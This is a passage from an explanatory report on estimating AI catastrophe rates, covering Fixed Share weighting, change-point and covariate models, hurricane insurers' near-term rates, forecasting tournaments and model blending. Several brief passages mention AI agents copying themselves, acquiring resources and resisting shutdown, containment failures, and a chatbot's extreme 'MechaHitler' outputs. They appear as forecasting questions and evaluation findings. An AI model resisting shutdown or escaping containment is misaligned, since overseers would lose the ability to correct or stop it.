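*Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (Koolen and van Erven, 2010) describes the method as behaving like ordinary Bayesian averaging with probability 1 − α and starting again from the prior with probability α. Setting α to 0.1 therefore assumes that the world changes about once in ten years, and that nobody can guess which model will suit it afterwards.

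The next table compares ordinary Bayesian weights with both remedies. It gives the weights on Low, Middle and High, followed by the combined rate in brackets.

| Method | Four quiet years | Thirty quiet years | Thirty quiet years, then a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian averaging | 0.53, 0.39, 0.08 (0.09) | 0.92, 0.08, 0.00 (0.03) | 0.70, 0.30, 0.00 (0.04) |
| Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | 0.47, 0.39, 0.14 (0.12) | 0.51, 0.39, 0.10 (0.10) | 0.10, 0.39, 0.51 (0.30) |
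| Fixed Share, α = 0.1 | 0.49, 0.38, 0.13 (0.11) | 0.64, 0.28, 0.08 (0.08) | 0.22, 0.40, 0.39 (0.24) |

After four years, the three methods hardly differ. After thirty, Bayesian averaging has reduced High's weight to almost zero, and a catastrophe in the following year doesn't raise it much. This is right if the rate is constant but dangerous if it has just risen. Under Fixed Share, High keeps about 8% of the weight through any number of quiet years, so one event is enough to make its weight substantial again.

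A model that is losing to its rivals may still be worth keeping, as a recent example from economics illustrates. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combined three forecasts of UK inflation using a variant of Fixed Share. One of the three drew on millions of individual price changes. Before 2020 it did worse at every horizon than a simple forecast based on past inflation, but in the volatile years afterwards it did better at nearly every horizon. The combined forecast kept pace with the simple one before 2020 and beat it at all 24 monthly horizons afterwards. Even with new data every month, the weight on the price-change forecast did not peak until 2023, some three years after the upheaval began.

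*Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) identifies two drawbacks of Fixed Share. The forecaster has to choose the switching rate α in advance, and the extra loss from allowing for switches keeps growing with the number of observations even if few switches occur. The paper describes ways to learn α from the data, but it can't be learned from four quiet years.

Another weakness is that the method can only switch to models already on the list. Shalizi, Klinkner and colleagues (2011), in *Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles*, point out that none of the original models may be any good once conditions differ from anything their builders anticipated. They propose continually adding models fitted only to recent data. For US economic growth, with 252 quarterly observations, they added one every four years. A similar model for AI catastrophes would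 be fitted to the last few years without a catastrophe, so it would estimate a rate of zero. New models would therefore have to come from new ideas about how a catastrophe might happen.

### What a regret bound guarantees

The main attraction of Fixed Share is a mathematical guarantee that requires no assumptions about how the world works. Regret is the difference between a forecaster's total loss and that of the best model, or the best sequence of models, picked with hindsight. Let N be the number of models, T the number of observations, and s the number of times the best sequence switches from one model to another. Koolen and van Erven's proof implies that, with equal starting weights, the probability Fixed Share gives to the whole record is at least

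α^s × (1 − α)^(T − 1 − s) / N^(s + 1)

times the probability that the best sequence gave it. This holds for any data whatsoever, including data that an adversary has chosen to embarrass the forecaster.

With 252 observations, three models and one switch, the best choice of α guarantees a factor of about 1 in 6,100. This is an average loss of only 3.4% of the probability per observation, and few methods guarantee as much under such weak assumptions.

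With four observations, the same formula guarantees at best 1/61 of the probability that the best one-switch sequence of models gives the record, or 1/111 if α is 0.1. High gave four quiet years about 1/7 of the probability that Low did, so a modeller who ignored the record and used High throughout would easily have met the one-switch guarantee. The guarantee relative to a single model used throughout is stricter, at about 1/4 when α is 0.1. High does not meet it, but a modeller who used Middle throughout without looking at the data would.

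A regret bound guarantees only that the forecaster did nearly as well as the best available sequence of models on past data, not that it will do well next year. More data would not remove this limit. Shalizi and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove a bound on future losses when the process may change in arbitrary, unknown ways, since this would amount to solving the problem of induction. A forecaster can also have low regret and still make terrible forecasts if every model on the list was terrible.

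### Looking for a change point

The methods above allow for change without describing it. A change-point model describes it explicitly, for instance by assuming that the rate starts at Low's 0.02 and jumps to High's 0.5 at some unknown date. Let h be the chance of the jump at the start of each year and p the probability that it has already happened. At the start of a year, p becomes

p + h × (1 − p)

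and at the end the modeller applies Bayes' rule to what happened during the year.

With h at 10%, the model forecasts 0.07 catastrophes in the first year and, after four years without one, 0.13 in the fifth. The forecast nearly doubles because the chance that a jump has happened grows faster each year than the lack of catastrophes reduces it. The four years without a catastrophe lower the probability that the jump has happened by year five from 41% to 23%.

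If h is 1% instead, the forecast for year five is 0.03. The four quiet years favour 1% over 10% by only about 1.3 to 1, which is too weak to decide between them, even though the choice changes the forecast by a factor of four. A catastrophe in the fourth year would increase the disagreement. A modeller who assumed 10% would be 81% confident that the rate had jumped, while one who assumed 1% would put that probability at 26% and think bad luck more likely. No method can reliably tell from one event whether it is an outlier or the result of a changed rate.

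Underlying rates may change gradually, and Shalizi and colleagues warn that there is often little reason to expect abrupt breaks instead. Abraham and colleagues had to decide what kind of change to model when they looked for phases in AI incidents. For self-driving cars, they used a model that can move back and forth between hidden states. For deepfakes, they used an algorithm that divides a series into segments with sharp boundaries, because deepfake incidents seemed to have shifted permanently. Both choices are reasonable, but each assumes in advance what kind of change to expect. The self-driving series had no incidents in 57% of months, which left too few incidents to test formally how many hidden states to use.

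### Tying the rate to something measurable

A modeller who thinks that use or capability drives the rate can put that belief into the model. The measured driver is called a covariate. If x is a measure of capability and x₀ its value in the first year, one simple form is

rate = starting rate × (x / x₀)^b

Suppose that task length doubles every four months, and so grows eightfold a year. With a starting rate of 0.02, b = 0 gives Low, and b = 1/3, where the catastrophe rate grows with the cube root of task length, gives Rising. With b = 1, the rates over four years would be 0.02, 0.16, 1.28 and 10.24, and the probability of four quiet years would be less than 1 in 100,000.

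A quiet record can therefore rule out fast-growing models only if they combine a steep slope with a high starting rate. If the starting rate is 0.00002 instead, a model with b = 1 predicts 0.012 catastrophes in the four years and fits the record slightly better than Low does. It then predicts 0.08 in the fifth year and 0.66 in the sixth.

Precursors could help to estimate b because they are more common than catastrophes, but they capture only part of it, since capability may also change the escalation probability. Capability can also exceed the range that tests measure reliably. By May 2026, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview handled tasks of at least 16 hours, because METR's existing tasks do not give reliable measurements beyond that.

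Forecasting the rate also requires forecasting the covariate. *Predicting basin and landfalling hurricane numbers from sea surface temperature* combines three forecasts of Atlantic temperatures with two formulas for turning temperature into hurricanes. The six predictions range from 8.9 to 9.9 Atlantic hurricanes a year, averaged over five years. The exponential formula always predicts more hurricanes than the linear one, and the gap widens where temperatures rise quickly. The range is narrow because ocean temperatures change slowly compared with AI capabilities. Over several years of eightfold growth, the choice of formula could easily matter more than everything else in a catastrophe model.

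### The five-year hurricane rates

Hurricanes are the best documented case of an industry that tried, with good reason, to replace a long-term rate with a current one. *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance* (Dietz and Niehörster, 2020) reports that several insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) failed after Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992, mainly because they had relied on losses from the previous two decades. Those decades had been unusually quiet, with an average of 1.5 intense Atlantic hurricanes a year from 1971 to 1991, compared with 2.2 a year from 1944 to 1991. The value of insured property had also been changing, so past losses were out of date even for storms of the same strength.

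Insurers then turned to specialist firms whose computer models simulate thousands of possible storms. These models used long-term average frequencies until the 2004 and 2005 seasons caused more than $80 billion in insured losses. PropertyCasualty360 (2006) reported that in March 2006 Risk Management Solutions (RMS) raised its modelled frequency of major US landfalls by more than 30% and switched to a five-year view. RMS expected this to raise estimates of average insured losses by 40% along the Gulf Coast and in Florida and the Southeast, and by 25–30% further north. Two other firms, AIR Worldwide and EQECAT, introduced similar models the same year.

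*Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period* (Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood, 2007) explains RMS's reasoning. Atlantic activity had been high since 1995, so a long-term average no longer described current conditions. RMS chose a five-year period because it covered insurers' uses of the models and was shorter than past spells of high or low activity, which had lasted for decades. RMS combined statistics with the opinions of an expert panel and estimated US activity at 20–35% above the long-term average, depending on storm strength.

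The statistics came from a suite of rival models. In *Five Year Prediction of the Number of Hurricanes*, Jewson, Bellone and colleagues (2009) describe the suite as covering a broad spectrum of viewpoints, to be used as a basis for the experts' discussion. Claims Journal (2006) reports that RMS presented a range of such models to seven leading scientists in October 2006 and kept the higher rates for 2007 to 2011. The weighting therefore depended on the scientists' judgement as well as on how well each model fitted the past.

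A more mechanical approach appears in a series of papers called *Year ahead prediction of US landfalling hurricane numbers*. The choice is between a long record, which may describe the wrong climate, and the eleven years from 1995 to 2005, which are few enough for chance to distort the average. The best mixture minimises

expected squared error = bias² + variance

For all US landfalls, this puts 67% of the weight on the recent years. The *Year ahead prediction* paper on intense storms gives them only 52% for major hurricanes, because rarer events make a short record noisier. No category 5 hurricane, the strongest kind, had made landfall in those eleven years, so their recent average was zero. The paper sensibly rejects the conclusion that such landfalls had become impossible.

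The third *Year ahead prediction* paper gives a long-term rate of 2.17 a year and a recent rate of 4.09 for major hurricanes anywhere in the Atlantic. Its best mixture is 3.84, with an expected error of 0.48, compared with 1.93 for the long-term rate. Nearly all of the long-term rate's error is bias, which the method calculates by assuming that the recent rate is the true current one. If the active period was about to end, the error figures would be wrong, and the calculation would not show it.

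Karen Clark, who founded AIR and later ran her own consultancy, checked the forecasts after three seasons, 2006 to 2008 (Clark 2009).

| | Long-term average | AIR | EQECAT | RMS | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic hurricanes | 17.7 | 22.0 | 24.1 | 25.2 | 19 |
| US landfalls | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 4 |
| Insured losses ($ billion) | 30 | 37.2 | 40.8 | 42 | 13.3 |

The firms had not published all of these predictions. Clark obtained them by applying each firm's overall percentage increase in losses to the long-term averages. This probably overstates the landfall forecasts, as she acknowledges, because the firms expected some of the extra damage to come from stronger storms rather than more storms.

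Slightly more hurricanes formed than the long-term average, so the firms were right about the direction of change at sea. But fewer than average came ashore, and losses were less than half the average. The equivalent for AI would be an above-average number of precursors with below-average harm.

Insured losses remained below what the near-term models had predicted. Canadian Underwriter's *Near-term models are overestimating insured damages* (2010) gives the same total of $13.3 billion for 2006 to 2009. Pielke's *Hurricane Damage Risk and Predictions* (2011) relates that, after the fifth season, Clark's firm reported minimal insured losses in four of the five years. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2011), the firm estimated that the models had overstated losses by up to $53 billion. Florida's regulator had not accepted any firm's short-term model by 2009, and RMS had withdrawn its own from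 the review.

RMS replied that Clark had misunderstood the models. It told PropertyCasualty360 that they were meant to estimate "the annual average number of landfalls over a rolling period", not to predict the number in a five-year period. This defence has some merit. If the true average was 2.4 landfalls a year, there was a 16% chance of four or fewer in three years. The four that occurred favour the long-term average over RMS's rate by only about 2 to 1. Even two more years without a landfall would have raised the ratio only to about 8 to 1. The long-term average had overestimated losses too, by more than a factor of two over the first three years.

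But the defence also makes the rates nearly impossible to test. If the long-term average of 1.7 landfalls a year is right, it takes about 21 years on average to reach a Bayes factor of 10 against a rate 40% higher. RMS reviewed its rates every year, and AIR changed its method after one year. In 2007 it stopped forecasting sea temperatures and assumed a typical warm ocean instead, and its predicted increase in losses fell from 40% to 16%. No version stayed in place long enough to gather the evidence needed to justify adopting or rejecting it. Pielke (2009) adds in *United States hurricane landfalls and damages* that with so many different predictions, some will beat the long-term average by luck, and that it will take decades to tell luck from skill.

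The lull that began in 2006 lasted much longer than the forecast period. No major hurricane made landfall in the United States until at least 2015, according to *Has Global Warming Increased U.S. Hurricane Damages?*, a page from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group. A forecaster who estimated the rate of major landfalls from those nine years alone would have put it at zero. Yet 2025 was the first year in a decade in which no hurricane of any strength made US landfall, according to *US Hurricanes 2025 in Review* (Pielke, 2025).

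## Weighting forecasters by their record on nearer questions

Hurricane modellers can check their estimated rates against each season's storms, but there have been no AI catastrophes to check a model against. A common substitute is to judge forecasters by their record on questions whose answers are now known. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, because nobody can yet check a forecast of artificial general intelligence itself.

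The Bayesian calculation used to weight models can also weight forecasters. It works for catastrophes only if forecasters who are right about the next few years also tend to be right about the rest of the century. The review calls this an open problem. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) says it is difficult because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

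### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test so far began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gathered 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for a five-month tournament. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record on short-run questions. The experts worked on AI, climate, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. Both groups answered questions about the next few years and about threats to humanity up to 2100, and tried to persuade each other, with little success. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction due to AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%.

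By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group gave to four AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
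| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The four outcomes are closely related, because AI systems improved faster than most people expected and anyone who underestimated that was likely to be wrong on all four. Multiplying the ratios as if the outcomes were independent would give a Bayes factor of about 65 in favour of the experts. Counting the four as a single observation of average strength gives a factor of only 2.8.

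The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, but the experts did worse on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts' forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air was nearly twice the superforecasters', and both were more than 30 times too high. So the experts may have done better on AI because they expect technology in general to move quickly, not because they understand AI better.

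FRI then compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This null result counts against a strong link between accuracy and either high or low risk estimates, but a moderate link is still possible. With 169 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be significant. A score on 38 questions is also partly luck, which weakens any measured correlation with skill. If lasting skill accounts for a fifth of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as 0.13, and FRI would probably have missed it, whereas a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.27 and would probably have shown up.

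Accuracy on nearer questions could still carry over to estimates of catastrophe risk, even if it has zero correlation with the size of those estimates. If the true risk lies near the middle of the estimates, good forecasters could cluster around it while poor ones miss it on both sides, which would produce no correlation. But the result does imply that giving more weight to the forecasters with the best scores would hardly move the average estimate, at least so far.

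Another problem is that a forecaster can score well by predicting no change. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. An algorithm that always predicts no change will do well on such questions until the year of a catastrophe. That record is no reason to trust its forecasts of catastrophe, or those of a person who scored well for the same reason.

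### Looking for questions that would move both sides

Researchers can also ask people in advance which answers would change their minds. FRI tried this in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for cruxes, which were questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance of AI existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition of existential catastrophe covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years.

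The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited policymakers' and the public's reactions to AI that spring, not anything the sceptics had said.

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and Rosenberg and colleagues collected quick forecasts on 33 of them. To value a crux for one person, they needed the probability c that the event happens, the person's current estimate p of the catastrophe, and the estimates p₁ and p₀ that the person would hold if the event did or did not happen. The value is

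c × K(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × K(p₀, p)

where K(x, p) = x ln(x / p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x) / (1 − p)). This is the improvement in log score that the person expects from learning the answer. Dividing by the value of being told outright whether the catastrophe will happen turns it into a percentage.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of a typical pair, using the aliases Blake and Yael.

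| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if there is such a finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if there is none | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

For Yael, the answer is worth 1.35% as much as knowing whether the catastrophe will happen. To see how far it would bring the pair together, Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two chances of a finding into one, 22%, by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Weighting the last two gaps by 22% and 78% gives 21.7 points, about one point less than today. The published reduction is slightly larger, 5.35% or 1.2 points, because it comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement. For estimates a and b, that measure is

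(a − b) × ln([a / (1 − a)] / [b / (1 − b)])

The gap would shrink mainly because Yael would worry less if nothing turned up. A positive finding would widen it in percentage points. In 2026, METR judged that agents could not withstand a determined effort to shut them down, which suggests that the event had not yet happened.

At 5% a question, it would take about 13 questions of this quality to halve the gap, even if they were independent. Nobody asked the participants how they would respond to several surprises at once, which might well move them more than the separate effects added together.

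Some of the slowness follows from probability theory. A person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, so someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance that they will ever put it at 1% or more. One sceptic noticed a related problem during the project. When asked how likely the next seven years were to change their forecast, the sceptic said about 50%, and that the change would almost certainly be upwards. The sceptic then concluded that the forecast must already be too low and raised it tenfold.

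But the 5% measures how far the participants expect to change their own minds. An outsider weighting the two camps can learn much more. The median concerned participant gave a positive finding from METR a 25% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%. Starting from equal weights, the outsider would give the concerned camp 96% after a positive finding and 43% after seven years without one. Such reweighting is justified only if being right about 2030 is evidence of being right about 2100. Forecasting Research Institute staff leave open whether it is, and how strong that evidence would be.

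The participants seem to rely on something other than track records. The most informative crux for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would raise their estimates. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve theirs, which would not change the median sceptic's estimate.

### Grading AI 2027

A detailed scenario can have a track record too. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI progress up to the end of 2027, when research by AI systems produces superintelligence. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first year with what happened. The graders calculated a pace for each measurable prediction, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 0.65.

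Accuracy varied a good deal between components. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October instead of June. The estimated boost that AI gives to AI research was well behind the forecast, but the graders now think this was mostly because they had set the starting value too high. One of them later wrote in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the forecast since the grading.

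The 65% depends on several choices. The graders averaged within categories first because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. The median of the individual predictions is 84%. METR's measure of task length, in its stricter 80% version, grew at 1.04 times the pace of the model behind the scenario but 0.66 times the pace of the erroneous graph originally published with the scenario. By simple arithmetic, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029 at 65% and in mid-2028 at 84%. The graders' own estimate, which allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, is mid-2030.

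*AI 2027*'s authors deserve credit for making predictions specific enough to grade and for publishing a grade below 1. The grade measures the pace of progress relative to the scenario. *AI 2027* gave no probability for progress at 65% of its predicted speed, so turning the grade into a weight against a rival scenario requires an assumption about how much error its authors expected. The AI Futures Project instead uses the grade to shift the dates within its own forecast.

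All the graded predictions also come from the part of the scenario before superintelligence. The prediction closest to an incident record was that chatbots in ordinary use would no longer produce episodes as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users prompted them. xAI's chatbot Grok later called itself "MechaHitler", but the graders could not decide how far this counted against the prediction, because users had prompted some of the behaviour.

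### From progress to catastrophe

There is a reasonable case for giving weight to a forecaster's good record on nearer questions. A US government-sponsored tournament from 2011 to 2015 showed that tracking accuracy can identify people who do much better than baseline forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research by Tetlock and others in which experts beat simple base rates on some kinds of question even over 25 years, though they were much less accurate over that period than over two years.

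Some catastrophe models also use the pace of progress as an input. In Rising, the rate of catastrophes doubles every year and reaches 0.32 in the fifth. If capability drives that growth and is advancing at 65% of the assumed speed, the fifth-year rate is 0.12. A forecaster's record on capability questions would then be directly relevant. The sceptics in FRI's project might partly agree, because much of their disagreement with the concerned group is about timing. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

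*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) favours superforecasters' estimates of biological catastrophe over experts', partly because superforecasters had done better at estimating ranges for the effects of development programmes. The paper calls this evidence scant, and the near-equal scores since then have weakened it. It also cites signs of pessimism among people with high estimates, and the finding that people with low estimates were better at predicting what others would say, though that finding is evidence only about how well they know other forecasters.

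The case against transfer seems stronger. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Forecasters who give similar short-run answers get similar scores, so those scores can't help us choose between their long-run forecasts. The paper suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely when embarrassing feedback was less likely. If so, forecasters with good short-run scores earned them under a threat of feedback that is missing from their long-run estimates.

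Forecasters who predict AI capabilities accurately may still misjudge their effects, even within a year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people. Their median forecasts were nearly exact on two of five benchmarks and 20 points too low on a third, Cybench. They expected three leading AI companies to have $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high", which it did. People who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

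FRI's project shows the difficulty most clearly. Rosenberg and colleagues define powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. If an existential catastrophe requires powerful AI, the risk is the chance of powerful AI by 2100 multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given powerful AI.

| | Powerful AI by 2100 | Catastrophe if so | Catastrophe by 2100 |
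|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 88% | 23% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 90% | 0.13% | 0.12% |

The middle column is approximate because it is calculated from the other two, which are group medians. Even so, the two camps give almost the same probability that powerful AI will arrive, while their probabilities of catastrophe if it does differ by a factor of about 170. If it arrived tomorrow, both camps would have been right about its arrival, and their estimates of catastrophe would remain about as far apart unless the early date itself alarmed the sceptics.

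It therefore seems better to weight each part of a forecaster's model by their record on that part than to weight the forecaster as a whole. Someone who has predicted benchmark results very well deserves extra weight on how capable AI will be in 2030, but little on whether safeguards will hold. The most useful nearer questions for judging forecasts about safeguards would be about precursors, such as how many containment failures METR will list next year and how many safeguards will fail in each. Few of the questions that have resolved so far were about precursors.

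## Combining the weighted models and using the result

A regulator or insurer has to turn the weights into something it can act on, whether they come from incidents or from forecasters' track records. After four quiet years, Bayesian averaging puts 0.534 of the weight on Low, 0.388 on Middle and 0.078 on High. The regulator or insurer can combine the three rates in more than one way, and some decisions do not need a combined figure.

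### Linear and geometric averages

With weights w and rates r, the two standard rules are

linear average = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

geometric average = r₁^w₁ × r₂^w₂ × r₃^w₃

The linear average is 0.089 catastrophes a year and the geometric average is 0.048. The High model has little weight but accounts for 44% of the linear average.

| Model | Weight | Rate | Weight × rate | Share of linear average |
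|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.534 | 0.02 | 0.011 | 12% |
| Middle | 0.388 | 0.1 | 0.039 | 44% |
| High | 0.078 | 0.5 | 0.039 | 44% |

The linear average is the right one if each weight is the probability that its model is true, because the average then equals the expected number of catastrophes next year. Bayesian weights are meant to be such probabilities. A linear average is also right for stacking weights, because they are chosen for use in one.

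The geometric average is easier to defend when the weights are fixed shares of trust in several people who will all see the same evidence. Suppose two equally trusted experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and 50%, then see evidence that is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. The geometric mean of their odds gives 33% whether the update comes before or after the averaging. A linear average gives 44% if the update comes first and 63% if the averaging comes first. Bayesian averaging removes this discrepancy by also giving more weight to the expert who better predicted the evidence, so the discrepancy is no reason to prefer the geometric average there.

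The geometric rule also lets a model with a very low rate pull the average far down, even if that model has little weight. Suppose a fourth model predicts one catastrophe in a million years and receives a tenth of the weight. The linear average falls from 0.089 to 0.080, but the geometric average falls from 0.048 to 0.016. If the fourth model's rate were exactly zero, the geometric average would be zero too. The linear rule has the opposite weakness, because a model that predicts a high rate can dominate the result despite a small weight. This seems the less serious fault when estimating expected harm.

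The estimated ten-year risk also depends on whether one averages the models' rates or their ten-year probabilities. The average rate of 0.089, held constant, implies a 59% chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years. Averaging the three models' ten-year probabilities gives 42%. This second figure is correct if one of the models is true, because that model's rate then applies in all ten years.

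### Equal weights against weights from past fit

Weighting the three models equally, regardless of the record, gives 0.21 catastrophes a year, more than twice the Bayesian figure. In several fields, equal weights have been surprisingly hard to improve on.

*Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections* (Weigel, Knutti and colleagues, 2010) uses a simple artificial version of climate projection to compare equal weights with the best possible weights and with wrong ones. It combines two models at a time and varies how much better one is than the other. Compared with equal weights, wrong weights could lose more information than the best weights gained, particularly when the climate's natural variability was high.

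Suppose two models make independent errors and one has twice the error variance of the other. The best weights are two thirds on the better model and one third on the worse, which reduces the expected squared error by 11% compared with equal weights. Swapping the two weights increases it by 33% compared with equal weights.

In practice, modellers have to base the weights on a limited number of past forecasts. If the errors follow a bell curve and a modeller weights each model by the inverse of its average squared error, weights based on four forecasts do about 7% worse than equal weights, even though one model is better. With 20 forecasts, they do about 7% better.

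In *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, Weigel describes a similar result for seasonal temperature forecasts, using two forecasting systems with 40 years of retrospective forecasts. Combining the systems with equal weights did substantially better than using either alone, and weights fitted to all 40 years did better still. Weights fitted to fewer than 20 years did worse than equal weights.

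Climate projections look decades ahead, so there are far fewer outcomes to check. Weigel adds that modellers have already used the existing observations to tune their models, and that processes that matter little today, such as carbon cycle feedbacks, may matter a great deal in a warmer climate. Both problems apply to AI. The first affects, for instance, catastrophe models revised after the Hugging Face incident, and the second arises if agents later become able to resist being shut down.

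Some climate projections depart from equal weighting of models. Knutti and colleagues (2017) accept that there is no agreed way to turn a model's match with past observations into a measure of its skill at projection, but they concluded from a study of Arctic sea ice that treating all models equally is meaningless for some questions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has also given less weight to models that ran too hot over the historical period when projecting global temperature. *To What Extent Does Discounting ‘Hot’ Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill* examines whether this helps with other quantities, such as rainfall, and begins its answer with "It depends."

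*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that a simple average of forecasts often beats more sophisticated weighting. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, a term that *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) traces to Stock and Watson in 2004. The usual explanation is that the weights are estimated with error. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarises an analysis by Smith and Wallis, who showed that a simple average can do better when the best weights are close to equal. Abrupt changes in the economy may also make weights based on past data unreliable.

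*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that weights must differ by a surprisingly large amount before the resulting difference in accuracy is meaningful, because variability in the models can outweigh it. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trained a neural network to combine two kinds of forecast, but the combination beat their plain average in only about 49–59% of cases, depending on the dataset. However, *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) found that equal weights did worse than most other methods at predicting the date of the season's first hard freeze.

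The puzzle is weaker evidence for equal weights on Low, Middle and High than it seems, because it arises mostly when the competing forecasts are about equally good, and these three rates differ by up to a factor of 25. Four quiet years are nearly seven times as probable under Low as under High, and equal weights would ignore that evidence. Equal weights seem a better default for models that fit the record almost equally well, such as rival accounts of why agents misbehave.

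### How insurers blend catastrophe models

Insurers have combined rival catastrophe models for years because the models disagree a great deal. Dietz and Niehörster cite the three leading vendors' estimates of the insured loss from a 1-in-250-year Florida hurricane, meaning a loss with a 0.4% chance of being exceeded in any year. The estimates ranged from $54 billion to $151 billion. The arithmetic mean of the lowest and highest is about $103 billion, and the geometric mean is about $90 billion. If the highest estimate were right, an insurer prepared for $103 billion would be about $48 billion short.

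*Catastrophe Model Blending* (Mao, 2015) explains the two main blending methods. Severity blending averages the losses at a given probability. If the 1-in-100-year loss is $3 billion in one model and $4 billion in another, an equal blend puts it at $3.5 billion. Frequency blending averages the probabilities of a given loss. If a $4 billion loss has a 0.5% chance in one model and a 1% chance in the other, an equal blend puts the chance at 0.75%.

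Severity blending loses information that frequency blending keeps. In one of Mao's examples, the largest event has a 0.1% chance each year and causes a loss of 5,000 in one model and 3,504 in the other. Frequency blending keeps both losses and gives each a 0.05% chance. Severity blending replaces them with a single loss of about 4,250, so the result no longer includes the worst case. It also breaks the link between losses and particular storms, which an insurer needs to see which of its policies would pay out together.

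Insurers can also use different weights for different perils. *Managing Catastrophe Model Uncertainty, Issues and Challenges*, by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, notes that some models do better for certain perils, regions or types of property. An insurer might trust one vendor on Florida wind and another on Californian earthquakes. Mao suggests choosing weights by comparing each model's assumptions with historical events, current science and the insurer's own claims. But if the weights change at a state border, a storm that crosses it will have a different frequency on each side. Guy Carpenter calls the best way to set weights "still unresolved". It also warns that using several models cannot make up for the limited historical record they all rely on.

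Regulators limit insurers' choice of models. The Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025) require insurers to estimate hurricane losses for their rates using a model or method that the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (FCHLPM) has found acceptable or reliable. For flood losses on homes, the law also allows a straight average of results from accepted models (Public.Law, *Fla. Stat. 627.062*). The hurricane clause does not mention averaging and leaves further rules to a separate section. Approval is also temporary. For example, FCHLPM (2025) accepted one version of Moody's hurricane model for residential rate filings until 1 November 2027.

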